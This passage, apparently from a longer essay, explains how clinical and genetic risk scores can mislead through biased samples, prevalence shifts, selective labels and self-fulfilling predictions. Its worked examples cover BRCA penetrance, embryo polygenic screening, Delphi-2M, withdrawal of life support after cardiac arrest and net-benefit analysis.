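Clinical labels can still distort how well such models appear to work. Some older tools were trained on variants already labeled pathogenic, so testing them on the same variants can reflect memorization as much as predictive skill. Testing on different variants from the same genes can also inflate the results. If nearly all the labeled variants in a gene are pathogenic, a model can score well by rating every variant in that gene as pathogenic, even if it cannot distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

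Laboratories use software predictions as evidence when they label variants, which can inflate a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose a tool classifies 80% of variants correctly, and laboratories followed it for 30% of the labels. It will agree with all of those labels, including the wrong ones, and with 80% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is then 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80%, or 86%. Developers can avoid this by testing the tool against labels that predate it or against results from laboratory experiments. AlphaMissense and popEVE train without clinical labels, but this removes only part of the problem, because calibration and testing may still depend on those labels.

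### Correcting for too many patients in the data

Halbritter and Olinger report that the polycystic kidney model's positive and negative predictive values were both about 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the people it flagged had the disease, as did about 30% of those it did not flag. These figures are possible only if 30% to 70% of the people in the test sample had the disease. The sample therefore cannot represent ordinary patients, since only about 1 in 750 people in the training records had it.

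Developers often enrich their data with patients in this way, because a model learns little about a disease from a sample with hardly any cases. But the resulting scores are too high for a population in which the disease is rarer. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of illness in the target population / odds of illness in the training data).

Suppose a model trained on data in which half the people were ill gives someone a score of 70%. That score corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The overall odds of illness were 1 in the training data, but they are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111, in a target population where a tenth of people are ill. The corrected odds for this person are 2.33 × 0.111 / 1 = 0.26, which is a risk of about 21%. Someone with a risk threshold of 40% would act on the original score but not on the corrected one.

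The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. A developer who checks only discrimination won't notice that it is missing. The correction also requires a good estimate of how common the disease is in the target population. If 5% of people are ill instead of 10%, the same score of 70% becomes 11% after correction.

Geneticists use the same rule to estimate penetrance from patients:

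penetrance = prevalence × share of patients with the variant / share of the population with the variant.

*The penetrance of rare variants in cardiomyopathy-associated genes* applied this approach to 10,400 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and about 293,000 people from reference collections. It estimated that 1 in 543 people have the disease and that penetrance by late adulthood is 23% for pathogenic variants and 7% for variants labeled likely pathogenic. The prevalence and the 23% penetrance imply that pathogenic variants were about 125 times as common among patients as in the population. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* applied the same formula to UK Biobank data and noted that its estimates mainly reflect risk in middle age.

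### When the correction fails

The correction is exact if the score is calibrated in the training data and selection into that data depended only on the outcome. The second condition means that the ill people in the data are typical of all ill people and the healthy people of all healthy people, though the two groups can appear in any proportion.

Selecting patients by family history violates this condition. Suppose 10% of a population is ill, and a variant occurs in 20% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. The variant is four times as common among the ill, so a carrier's odds of illness are 4 × 10/90, which is a risk of about 31%. Suppose researchers instead recruit patients from families with many cases, and 60% of those patients have the variant. It then appears to be 12 times as common among the ill. A model trained on a sample where half the people are ill would estimate a carrier's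 risk at 92%. Correcting for the population's 10% rate of illness lowers that to 57%, still nearly twice the true figure.

| How researchers chose the patients | Carrier's risk in the half-ill sample | After correction | True risk in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among ill people | 80% | 31% | 31% |
| From families with many cases | 92% | 57% | 31% |

Recording family history helps only if the data also include enough patients with no family history of the disease. Unmeasured causes are harder to deal with. As Begg argued for BRCA, recruited families may share other causes of the disease, and adjusting for prevalence cannot separate the effect of those causes from the variant's.

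The correction can also make a good score worse. Suppose a disease is rarer at a screening clinic than in the hospital data only because the clinic's patients are younger. If the model already uses age, it gives these patients lower scores, and correcting for prevalence would count the age difference twice. A developer therefore has to know why prevalence differs between the two populations, as well as by how much.

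The cardiomyopathy estimates depend on the same condition. Doctors had referred the patients for genetic sequencing. If doctors were more likely to refer patients with affected relatives, the variants would be more common among referred patients than among all patients, and the 23% estimate would be too high.

### A disease model trained on volunteers

Delphi-2M is an example of selection that depends on much more than the outcome. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the kind of model behind chatbots to medical histories. The model treats each diagnosis as a language model treats a word, but with the patient's age attached. It predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next, and when, using the patient's diagnoses so far, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, but no genetic data.

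The researchers trained the model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1.93 million Danes without retraining. Its average discrimination in Denmark was 67%. The fairest comparison is with the 69% it achieved in a later period of UK Biobank, with a one-year gap between prediction and outcome. The more widely quoted 76% is for predicting the next diagnosis, which may be only weeks away.

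A loss of 2 percentage points is small, and Delphi-2M seems to have learned patterns that hold in both countries. But the researchers limited the Danish group to people aged 50 to 80, to match UK Biobank, so the test does not cover younger adults. The Danish result also concerns how well the model ranks people by risk, while the researchers checked its calibration on UK Biobank participants. For diabetes, the model did worse than a single standard blood test.

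Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that UK Biobank excludes people who died before they could join, which affects the model's estimates of mortality and of deadly diseases such as cancer. Mortality in the data jumps from zero when people join, and a model can wrongly attribute that jump to something researchers measured on the same day. Participants were also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population, and the healthy-volunteer bias that affects the BRCA estimates applies here too.

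The model's predictions also reflected which records were missing. UK Biobank combined questionnaires, family doctors' records, hospital records and registries, but not every participant had data from every source. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times as high in people who already had another hospital record. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but part arises because people without linked hospital records cannot have a hospital diagnosis in the data, however ill they are. A single correction for prevalence cannot remove this error, because its size differs from person to person.

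Shmatko and colleagues suggest using such models alongside existing methods to decide who should have diagnostic tests or join screening programs. A wrong score would then usually lead to an unnecessary test or a delayed one.

### Choosing embryos by polygenic score

Companies already sell risk scores for a choice that parents cannot reverse. In IVF, doctors fertilize eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the uterus. Parents with several embryos can choose among them by polygenic score. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) defines this score as a weighted count of the risk-raising variants that someone has. Each variant has a tiny effect, typically 0.1 to 1 millimeter for height, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026).

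Four US companies dominate the market for scoring embryos. Orchid predicts only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Nucleus Genomics adds eye color, baldness and left-handedness. Genomic Prediction, now trading as LifeView, sells an overall "embryo health score". Screening can cost as much as $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born after screening.

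Whether these products use machine learning depends on the definition. Forrest and colleagues' decision trees, AlphaMissense and Delphi-2M are all machine-learned models in the usual sense. A polygenic score is a simple sum, but computers estimate its weights from large datasets, so it inherits the biases of its data just as a neural network does. Herasight's scores, for instance, have weights for about 7.3 million variants. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that Nucleus scans embryos with AI. But Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* examined five Nucleus reports and found what looked like ordinary polygenic scores, nine of them apparently from a public catalog. Herasight is a competitor, and the reports were for adults rather than embryos.

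### Weaker prediction between siblings

Embryos from the same parents are siblings, so their scores differ less than those of unrelated people. Klausner and colleagues use a model in which people fall ill if their underlying susceptibility to a disease exceeds a threshold. If a score explains a share r² of the variation in susceptibility across the population, the part of the score that differs between siblings explains only r²/2.

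Many embryos also fail to implant or miscarry, so the embryo with the lowest score may never become a child. Klausner and colleagues were the first to include this in such a model, and they showed that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high. The effect is easy to see for type 2 diabetes, for which they assume a lifetime risk of 19.9% and a score that explains 21% of the variation. A rough calculation with their model gives these risks for the child:

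| How the parents choose | Child's risk |
|---|---|
| Without a score | 20% |
| Lowest score among five unrelated embryos | 7% |
| Lowest score among five siblings, if every embryo would be born | 10% |
| Lowest score among five siblings, if each has a 50% chance of birth | 14% |

Only the last row resembles what a couple with five embryos can expect. Klausner and colleagues and Herasight both point out that Genomic Prediction's calculator used unrelated people. For type 2 diabetes, the calculator showed a 38% relative reduction in risk. Herasight estimates a reduction of about 27% for siblings, before accounting for embryos that fail.

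A score can also predict less well within families because part of its apparent success comes from differences between families, such as income or diet. Herasight tested its scores within families and reports that 16 of 17 kept their predictive power, with osteoporosis the exception. Herasight also notes that in Genomic Prediction's own study of siblings, the benefit was not clearly different from zero for 11 of 20 diseases.

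Companies can make a score look better by including age when they test it. Orchid did this for Alzheimer's disease, according to Herasight. Older people are much more likely to have Alzheimer's, so age helps a model separate adult patients from healthy adults. Age cannot help parents choose between embryos, which are all the same age.

Independent evidence on siblings is limited. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, tested a breast cancer score on 184 Chinese women from families in which one sister had the disease and another did not. The score's discrimination was 60% (interval 52% to 68%), where 50% is chance. They then scored 1,722 embryos from couples having IVF to avoid a serious inherited disease. Choosing by score instead of by appearance lowered the chosen embryo's score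 by an average of 12 percentile points. By a rough calculation from the discrimination figure, that would reduce a 12% lifetime risk to about 11%. Wang and colleagues say their results do not demonstrate a health benefit.

### Ancestry and later generations

Most of the data behind polygenic scores come from people of European descent, and the scores predict less well for others. Herasight says its methods narrow the gap but do not close it, particularly for people of African descent. It estimates that when both parents have type 2 diabetes, screening ten embryos lowers the child's risk of the disease by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on ancestry.

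A company that scores an embryo in 2026 uses data from an earlier generation, adults who grew up decades ago, and the child may not develop the disease until the 2080s. Porneso gives the extreme example of a score based on the schooling of women in the 16th century, which would be useless today. Scores for diseases that depend heavily on diet or smoking may also lose accuracy, though probably less sharply.

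### The arguments for and against screening

The case for screening is strongest for families with a high baseline risk. Klausner and colleagues consider a couple with five embryos, a child with type 1 diabetes, and high risk scores of their own. Screening would lower the next child's risk from 4.45% to 2.24%, so about 45 such couples would have to use it to prevent one case. The benefit is much smaller for couples in general. An ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), cites a 35% relative reduction for the same disease. Because type 1 diabetes is rare, this amounts to 0.12 percentage points, or one case prevented for about every 830 couples.

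Supporters also point to the combined effect on many diseases. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claims most customers gain one to four years of healthy life for their child. When the blog's author tried Herasight's index on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years. Few couples have close to twenty embryos. In Wang and colleagues' data, which came from couples with unusually good prospects, only 55% of IVF cycles produced three or more transferable embryos.

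ASRM concludes that clinics should not offer the screening outside supervised research. It argues that the scores are unproven, that many patients have too few embryos to rank, and that couples may reject viable embryos or go through extra rounds of IVF in search of a better score. Choosing against one disease could also raise the risk of another that involves the same genes. The companies reply that they have carefully validated their estimates, but nobody can yet compare an embryo's score with the health of the adult it becomes.

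These objections matter more for some couples than for others. A couple already having IVF, with four healthy-looking embryos, must choose one to transfer first anyway, so they need only a score that ranks siblings better than chance. If the score is weak, they lose little besides the fee. A couple who start IVF only to use the scores, or who discard embryos because a report shows a high risk, need accurate absolute risks. Even in favorable tests, the scores distinguish only modestly between siblings, and there is no evidence that their absolute risks are calibrated for today's embryos.

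## When acting on a score changes the outcomes that test it

Nobody can yet check an embryo's score because the outcome lies decades ahead. With other scores, waiting doesn't help, because the decision prevents or causes the outcome. If a carrier has her ovaries removed because her estimated risk is high, nobody will learn whether she would have developed ovarian cancer without the surgery. If doctors withdraw life support because a patient's predicted chance of recovery is low, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct even if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

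### Cancers that surgery prevented

*Surgical Outcomes After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy Among BRCA1 and BRCA2 Carriers* followed 507 women after preventive mastectomies for a combined total of about 5,000 years, and one developed breast cancer. At the rate seen in women who kept their breasts, about 80 would have. Nobody can identify which women would have developed cancer without surgery, or show that the 507 had the same underlying risk as the women who kept their breasts.

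Researchers who estimate penetrance have to decide how to count women who have had their ovaries removed. If they treat such a woman as still at risk of ovarian cancer after the surgery, she adds healthy years that have nothing to do with her variant, and the estimate falls. Researchers usually stop counting her at the age of surgery, which statisticians call censoring. *A comprehensive model for familial breast cancer* censored women for both breast and ovarian cancer when they had their ovaries removed, because the operation was thought to lower both risks.

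In *Penetrance of Breast and Ovarian Cancer in Women* (2020), Chen, Bae and colleagues pooled seven BRCA studies that had handled ovary removal this way. They estimated the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at 65% for BRCA1 carriers and 61% for BRCA2 carriers, compared with 57% and 49% in the 2007 meta-analysis. Their estimates for ovarian cancer were 48% and 20%. They suggested that differences in the use of surgery partly explain why published estimates disagree.

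That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The seven studies include Mary-Claire King's New York study and two Manchester-area studies by Evans and colleagues, which found high risks in families that other researchers considered unrepresentative. Three of the seven were also in the earlier meta-analysis, so Chen and colleagues could not easily test whether the two sets of estimates differed by more than chance.

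As in the 2017 BRCA cohort, censoring makes the estimate too low if the women at highest risk are the most likely to have surgery, and the error can be large. Suppose that, of 100 carriers aged 40, half have a 60% remaining risk of ovarian cancer and half have a 20% risk, for an average of 40%. If 40 of the high-risk women and 10 of the low-risk women have surgery, the 50 who remain are mostly low-risk. Their average risk is

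(10 × 60% + 40 × 20%) / 50 = 28%.

A researcher who censors at surgery would report a risk of 28% instead of the true 40%. Family history influences which carriers choose surgery, so an underestimate of this kind is likely. If the records show who was at high risk, the researcher can estimate each group's risk separately and combine the estimates to get 40%. This method fails if women chose surgery for reasons nobody recorded, or if every high-risk woman had surgery.

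The problem grows as more carriers have the operation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 86% of BRCA1 carriers have their ovaries removed by age 50. They give a BRCA1 carrier's risk of ovarian cancer as 13% by age 50 and 48% by age 70, so where uptake is that high, most of the risk falls at ages when only one carrier in seven still has ovaries. They write that a direct check would require a representative group of carriers who decline the operation, but carriers who decline are unlikely to be representative when six in seven accept.

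### Deaths that follow a prediction

Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors use reflexes, scans and blood tests to predict whether they will wake. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, and doctors withdraw it from 40% to 80% of comatose survivors. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imaginary patient, Hans, whose family and doctor stop treatment after a poor prognosis. Their decision may be entirely reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, and the doctors will make the same mistake with the next patient.

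Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients in Pittsburgh. Of these, 620 woke and left the hospital alive, and 340 either left unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest, often with limits on their treatment. The recovery rate would be 26% if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86% if all of them could have.

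To narrow this range, 38 specialists reviewed the 1,431 cases. Three or more judged each case independently, estimating the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or higher, but everyone who reviewed the case did so in only 16%. All of a case's reviewers put the chance at 10% or higher in only 18 cases.

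The timing is more worrying. When doctors withdrew life support because they expected brain damage, they typically did so about 76 hours after the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours.

The specialists' estimates are also hard to check. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where patients with a poor prognosis usually die after life support is withdrawn. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, and the specialists reliably identified them. But the specialists saw those patients' records up to discharge, which made the test fairly easy.

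### Patients who stayed on life support

Better evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose after three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst.

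A single warning sign was unreliable in the first week. Among patients who later did well, 5 of 29 had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had a highly abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. By the second week, these figures had fallen to 1 of 33 and 0 of 20. None of the 16 patients with at least two warning signs by day 14 did well.

Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a recovery rate as high as 20%. But there were also no false alarms when two recommended signs were both bad in cohorts from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was rare or absent. These results are good evidence that the most pessimistic predictions are usually right, and not merely self-fulfilling. They don't help with most patients, though, because fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly had two bad signs.

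The German study has its own selection problem because it excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly under continued care. A statistical model fitted to the 101 included patients estimated at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. Goetze and colleagues reasonably conclude that doctors probably did not withdraw treatment from many people who would have recovered. Doctors in the study also knew the test results, and Elmer and colleagues point out that a doctor who expects a patient to die may treat less intensively even where withdrawal is forbidden.

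### A machine-learned model of recovery

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,497 patients from the Pittsburgh registry. Only 1,068 had an outcome from which a model could learn about recovery, and 68% of those had recovered. For the other 1,429, the researchers had only the specialists' estimates.

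Researchers compared two versions of a neural network. The first learned only from patients with known outcomes. It ranked those patients well, with 88% discrimination, but its predictions for the 1,429 patients without known outcomes differed from specialists' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points and were generally much more optimistic. The second version also learned to match the specialists' estimates, which reduced the average gap to 5 points while discrimination among patients with known outcomes stayed at 88%.

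The two versions had equally good discrimination, but the second was far too pessimistic about patients with known outcomes. A developer who checked only discrimination would miss this. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), rose from 0.12 for the first version to 0.41 for the second. Predicting 50% for everyone would have scored 0.25. Nobody knows which version is more accurate for the 1,429, since the specialists may be wrong too.

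Developers have often counted every death after treatment was withdrawn as a failure to recover, without addressing whether the patient would have recovered if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way mostly learns when doctors used to withdraw treatment.

### How an accurate model can do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients and still appear to perform well. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy.

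The example has no figures, so suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the hospital treats those with a predicted chance of survival above 50%.

| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Survive six months with radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Survive six months without it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's prediction, from past patients | 60% | 40% |
| Treated under the new rule | Yes | No |
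| Survive under the new rule | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The new rule causes 20 more deaths, and its only benefit is fewer side effects. With only two groups, discrimination is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing tumors.

before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 60%

after: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 71%

The model seems to have improved because the hospital made its pessimistic predictions come true.

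The proof covers a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, the model adds one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good prognosis, using the model harms patients whenever the treatment would have helped those who no longer get it, and the model's discrimination rises. This holds however accurate the model was on past patients. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, discrimination sometimes rose by more than 10 percentage points while patients did worse. Life support after cardiac arrest resembles this case because patients start on it and doctors withdraw it from those with the worst predictions.

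A good risk score can look inaccurate when doctors treat the people at highest risk. Suppose a model identifies one group with a 40% risk of a heart attack and another with 20%, and treatment halves the risk in the first group. Both groups now have a 20% risk, so the model's discrimination, its ability to separate people who will have heart attacks from those who won't, falls to 50%, no better than chance. A hospital that monitored only discrimination might scrap the model even though treatment based on it had prevented many heart attacks. Preventive surgery has the same effect on the measured discrimination of a good cancer risk score.

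In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new data, it would predict 20% survival, which would match the outcomes and make radiotherapy for these patients look even more futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes.

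### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and they call labels selective when past decisions determine which cases have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have missed his trial or committed another crime. Banks never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. A developer who tests a score on released defendants therefore measures its accuracy only for the kind of people judges already release.

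*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes outcomes that are missing because of a decision from outcomes that the decision changed. Changed outcomes are easier to overlook because the database looks complete. For a jailed defendant, the outcome field is blank. But a patient whose life support was stopped has a recorded death, and a woman whose ovaries were removed has a record showing no ovarian cancer.

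Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. In a small mathematical example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model to its most extreme setting, even though the results contain no information about the rejected applicants.

A common correction is to give extra weight to people with known outcomes who resemble those without. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such methods often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, for instance, no similar defendant has a known outcome. They suggest relying on experts' agreement where it is strong, so that if experts consistently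 reject a type of case, the model treats its outcome as bad. This is sensible if the experts have good evidence, but after cardiac arrest they may agree only because they have all watched the same kinds of patients die after life support was withdrawn.

### Randomizing access to the score

The most direct remedy is a trial that randomly chooses which doctors can see the score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. In the radiotherapy example, 80 of 200 patients would survive under doctors who used the model and 100 of 200 under doctors who did not, so the harm would be obvious. The trial needs enough doctors or hospitals for the two groups to be comparable, and doctors without the score must not learn it from colleagues.

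If every hospital will eventually get the score, they can receive it in random order. Researchers then have to separate the score's effect from other changes in care over the same period, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do.

Such a trial is ethical only while doctors are unsure whether the score helps. It measures the effect of using the score, not what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment. To learn that, researchers would have to randomize the treatment itself. A bank can do this by lending to a few applicants it would normally reject, but doctors cannot ethically remove healthy stomachs or withdraw life support at random. A hospital might randomly assign some patients to a longer wait before withdrawing life support, but only if those patients would have accepted it. For cancers that take decades to appear, even an ethical trial may finish too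 late to be useful.

### Comparing doctors who decide differently

Researchers can sometimes learn from doctors' past decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to estimate missing outcomes, an approach earlier researchers had applied to judges.

Suppose a hospital's rota assigns comatose patients to two doctors more or less at random. Of every 100 patients, the first doctor withdraws life support from 30, and 25 recover. The second withdraws it from 50, and 22 recover. The second doctor's extra 20 withdrawals prevented three recoveries, so those 20 patients would have had about a 15% chance of recovering if life support had continued.

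The calculation assumes that the rota does not send sicker patients to one doctor, that the doctors otherwise give equally good care, and that the second would withdraw treatment from every patient for whom the first would. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 1,000 patients per doctor, a difference of three recoveries per 100 could still be due to chance. The calculation applies only to patients about whom the doctors would disagree. If both would always withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, the number of those patients who would have recovered cannot be estimated from their records.

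### Predicting risk without treatment

A model can also estimate a person's risk separately with and without treatment. For BRCA1 carriers, *A Competing Risks Model with Binary Time Varying Covariates* (2020) puts the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at 61% for women who keep their ovaries and 50.5% for those who have them removed at 40. These two figures are more useful to a woman considering the operation than a single average across women who did and didn't have it. Many models still can't provide both. According to *Risk prediction models for breast cancer integrating family history of breast cancer* (2026), breast cancer models often ignore preventive operations or the age at which women had them.

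The two figures show the effect of surgery only if the researchers accounted for everything that influences both a woman's choice and her risk, and it is doubtful that they did. The confidence intervals overlap, and a later review, *Breast Cancer Risk and Breast-Cancer-Specific Mortality following Risk-Reducing Salpingo-Oophorectomy in BRCA Carriers*, linked ovary removal to less breast cancer in BRCA2 carriers but not in BRCA1 and BRCA2 carriers combined. Part of the 10-point difference for BRCA1 may therefore come from which women chose the operation.

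The method also needs some untreated people with each combination of risk factors. If all CDH1 carriers with three affected close relatives had their stomachs removed at 20, a model could still estimate the next such carrier's risk without surgery, but only by extrapolating from families unlike hers.

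## Validating a score before irreversible use

After an operation, it may be impossible to tell whether the outcome a score predicted would have occurred, so the best time to test a score is before anyone acts on it. A developer should define whom the score is for and what it predicts, test it on people recruited differently from those used to build it, check its calibration, follow people over time, and find out whether using the score improves their health. Each of these steps would have exposed a mistake in past penetrance estimates.

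### Defining the population and the outcome

A developer has to state the target population, the outcome, and the age or date by which the outcome would occur. Several past errors in genetics came from not doing this, and nobody needed new data to spot them. The linkage studies estimated BRCA1 risk in families with many cancers, but some accounts applied the figure to every carrier. The Exeter team marked a lifetime-risk threshold on a chart of risks by age 60. Early CDH1 studies counted every stomach cancer, but a carrier considering surgery mainly needs to know her chance of an advanced one. The machine-learned penetrance score from New York would also fall short, because it is not tied to any age.

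Different doctors also need to apply the definition the same way. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52. A model trained on one radiologist's labels would partly learn that radiologist's habits.

### Testing on people recruited differently

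In internal validation, developers usually hold back some of their data and test the model on it. This can show that a model has memorized its training cases, but the held-back people were selected in the same way as everyone else in the data. External validation uses new people, from another place or a later period. For 104 models of heart and vascular disease, median discrimination was 76% in the data used to develop them and 64% in new data. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the drop to the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

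Internal validation can miss much worse failures. One neural network seemed to predict hip fractures from X-rays, with 78% discrimination on held-back images. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, other traits, scanner and scan priority, discrimination fell to 52%, barely better than chance. The network had apparently relied more on differences in who gets scanned and how than on the bones.

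The validation study should also recruit people in a different way from the original study. The BRCA linkage studies all used families with many cancers, and studying more such families, even in another country, would probably have given a similar figure. The CDH1 estimate was better tested in 2019, when Roberts and colleagues studied families whose variants were found through broader genetic testing, and the estimated risk fell sharply.

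### Samples with opposite biases

When every available sample is biased, researchers can triangulate by comparing samples that are biased in opposite directions, such as clinic families and healthy volunteers. The true value should lie between the two estimates.

A range like this can settle a decision even if the exact risk is unknown. For a BRCA1 carrier with no affected close relatives, the two kinds of study estimate the risk of breast cancer by age 60 at 23% and 43%. She needs a better estimate only if the risk at which she would choose surgery lies between those figures. For the HNF4A diabetes variant, the range is from under 10% to 75%, which is too wide to help most people.

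Triangulation works only if researchers know the direction of each bias. A clinic sample can overstate risk because of how families joined the study. It can also understate risk because the women at highest risk have surgery and are no longer counted, so the net bias could be in either direction.

Rare variants are another problem. Wright and colleagues began with 4,585 variants in UK Biobank, but the gene chips then in use measured only 1,244 of them well. Of these, 27 were clearly associated with at least one of the 401 traits tested. Sequencing measures rare variants more reliably, but it doesn't increase the number of carriers in the sample.

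### The cost of an inflated risk

Even a small study can reveal a gross calibration error, and the cost of missing one can be calculated. The usual measure is net benefit, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare to a trader's profit. Useful operations are the income and unnecessary operations are the expenses, but the two are in different currencies, so the formula needs an exchange rate:

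net benefit = U/n − (N/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of people, t is the risk threshold, U is the number of operations on people who would have fallen ill without one, and N is the number on people who would have stayed healthy without one. The ratio t/(1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary operation divided by the benefit of a useful one, or H/B in the earlier threshold rule. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the harm of four unnecessary operations equals the benefit of one useful one.

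Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk, their doctors tell them all that it is 70%, and each has a threshold of 20%. They all choose surgery, which is useful for 100 of them and unnecessary for 900:

0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.125.

If nobody had surgery, the net benefit would be 0, so using the inflated figure does as much harm as denying 125 people surgery that would have prevented their cancer. With the correct figure of 10%, all 1,000 people would have declined surgery.

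A perfect ranking doesn't prevent this harm. Suppose a score gives 80% to the 100 people who will fall ill and 69% to the 900 who won't. Its discrimination is 100%, because everyone who will fall ill ranks above everyone who won't. But all 1,000 scores are above 20%, so everyone has surgery and the net benefit is still −0.125. A clinic that operated only above 75% would get every decision right, but it could find that cutoff only by comparing the scores with people's outcomes.

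Scores that are too low also cause harm. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. A man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would then hear that his risk is 4% and decide against a biopsy.

Biased recruitment can also make a harmful policy look beneficial. In a sample where half the people are ill, operating on everyone has a net benefit of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. In the population with a 10% risk, the same policy has a net benefit of −0.125. As its title suggests, *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls for reweighting such samples before calculating measures like net benefit.

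The result also depends on the threshold. At 9%, operating on all 1,000 people would have a positive net benefit of about 0.01. Vickers and colleagues therefore advise researchers to first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, then check whether the score does better than treating everyone or no one across that range. The threshold should be based on the harms and benefits of treatment, not on where the score performs best.

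### Calibration within groups

A score can be right on average and wrong for almost everyone. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people have three close relatives with stomach cancer and a 38% risk, as in the 2024 CDH1 study. For the average to be 10%, the other 900 must have a risk of about 7%. At a threshold of 20%, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Who has surgery | Useful operations | Unnecessary operations | Net benefit |
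|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, after hearing 70% | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| No one, after hearing the average of 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 100 with a strong family history | 38 | 62 | +0.0225 |

The average is accurate, but it would lead the people who would benefit most from surgery to decline it. Checking calibration separately by family history would have shown that no single CDH1 risk estimate suited everyone. Checking by ancestry could have exposed the false heart-disease labels in Boston, because the variants were common among healthy Black Americans.

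These checks need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, usually the people who fall ill. If the lifetime risk is 10%, validation needs lifelong records for 1,000 to 2,000 carriers, and as many again for each subgroup with a similar risk. The 2024 study, the largest of CDH1 so far, included 123 carriers who had had stomach cancer.

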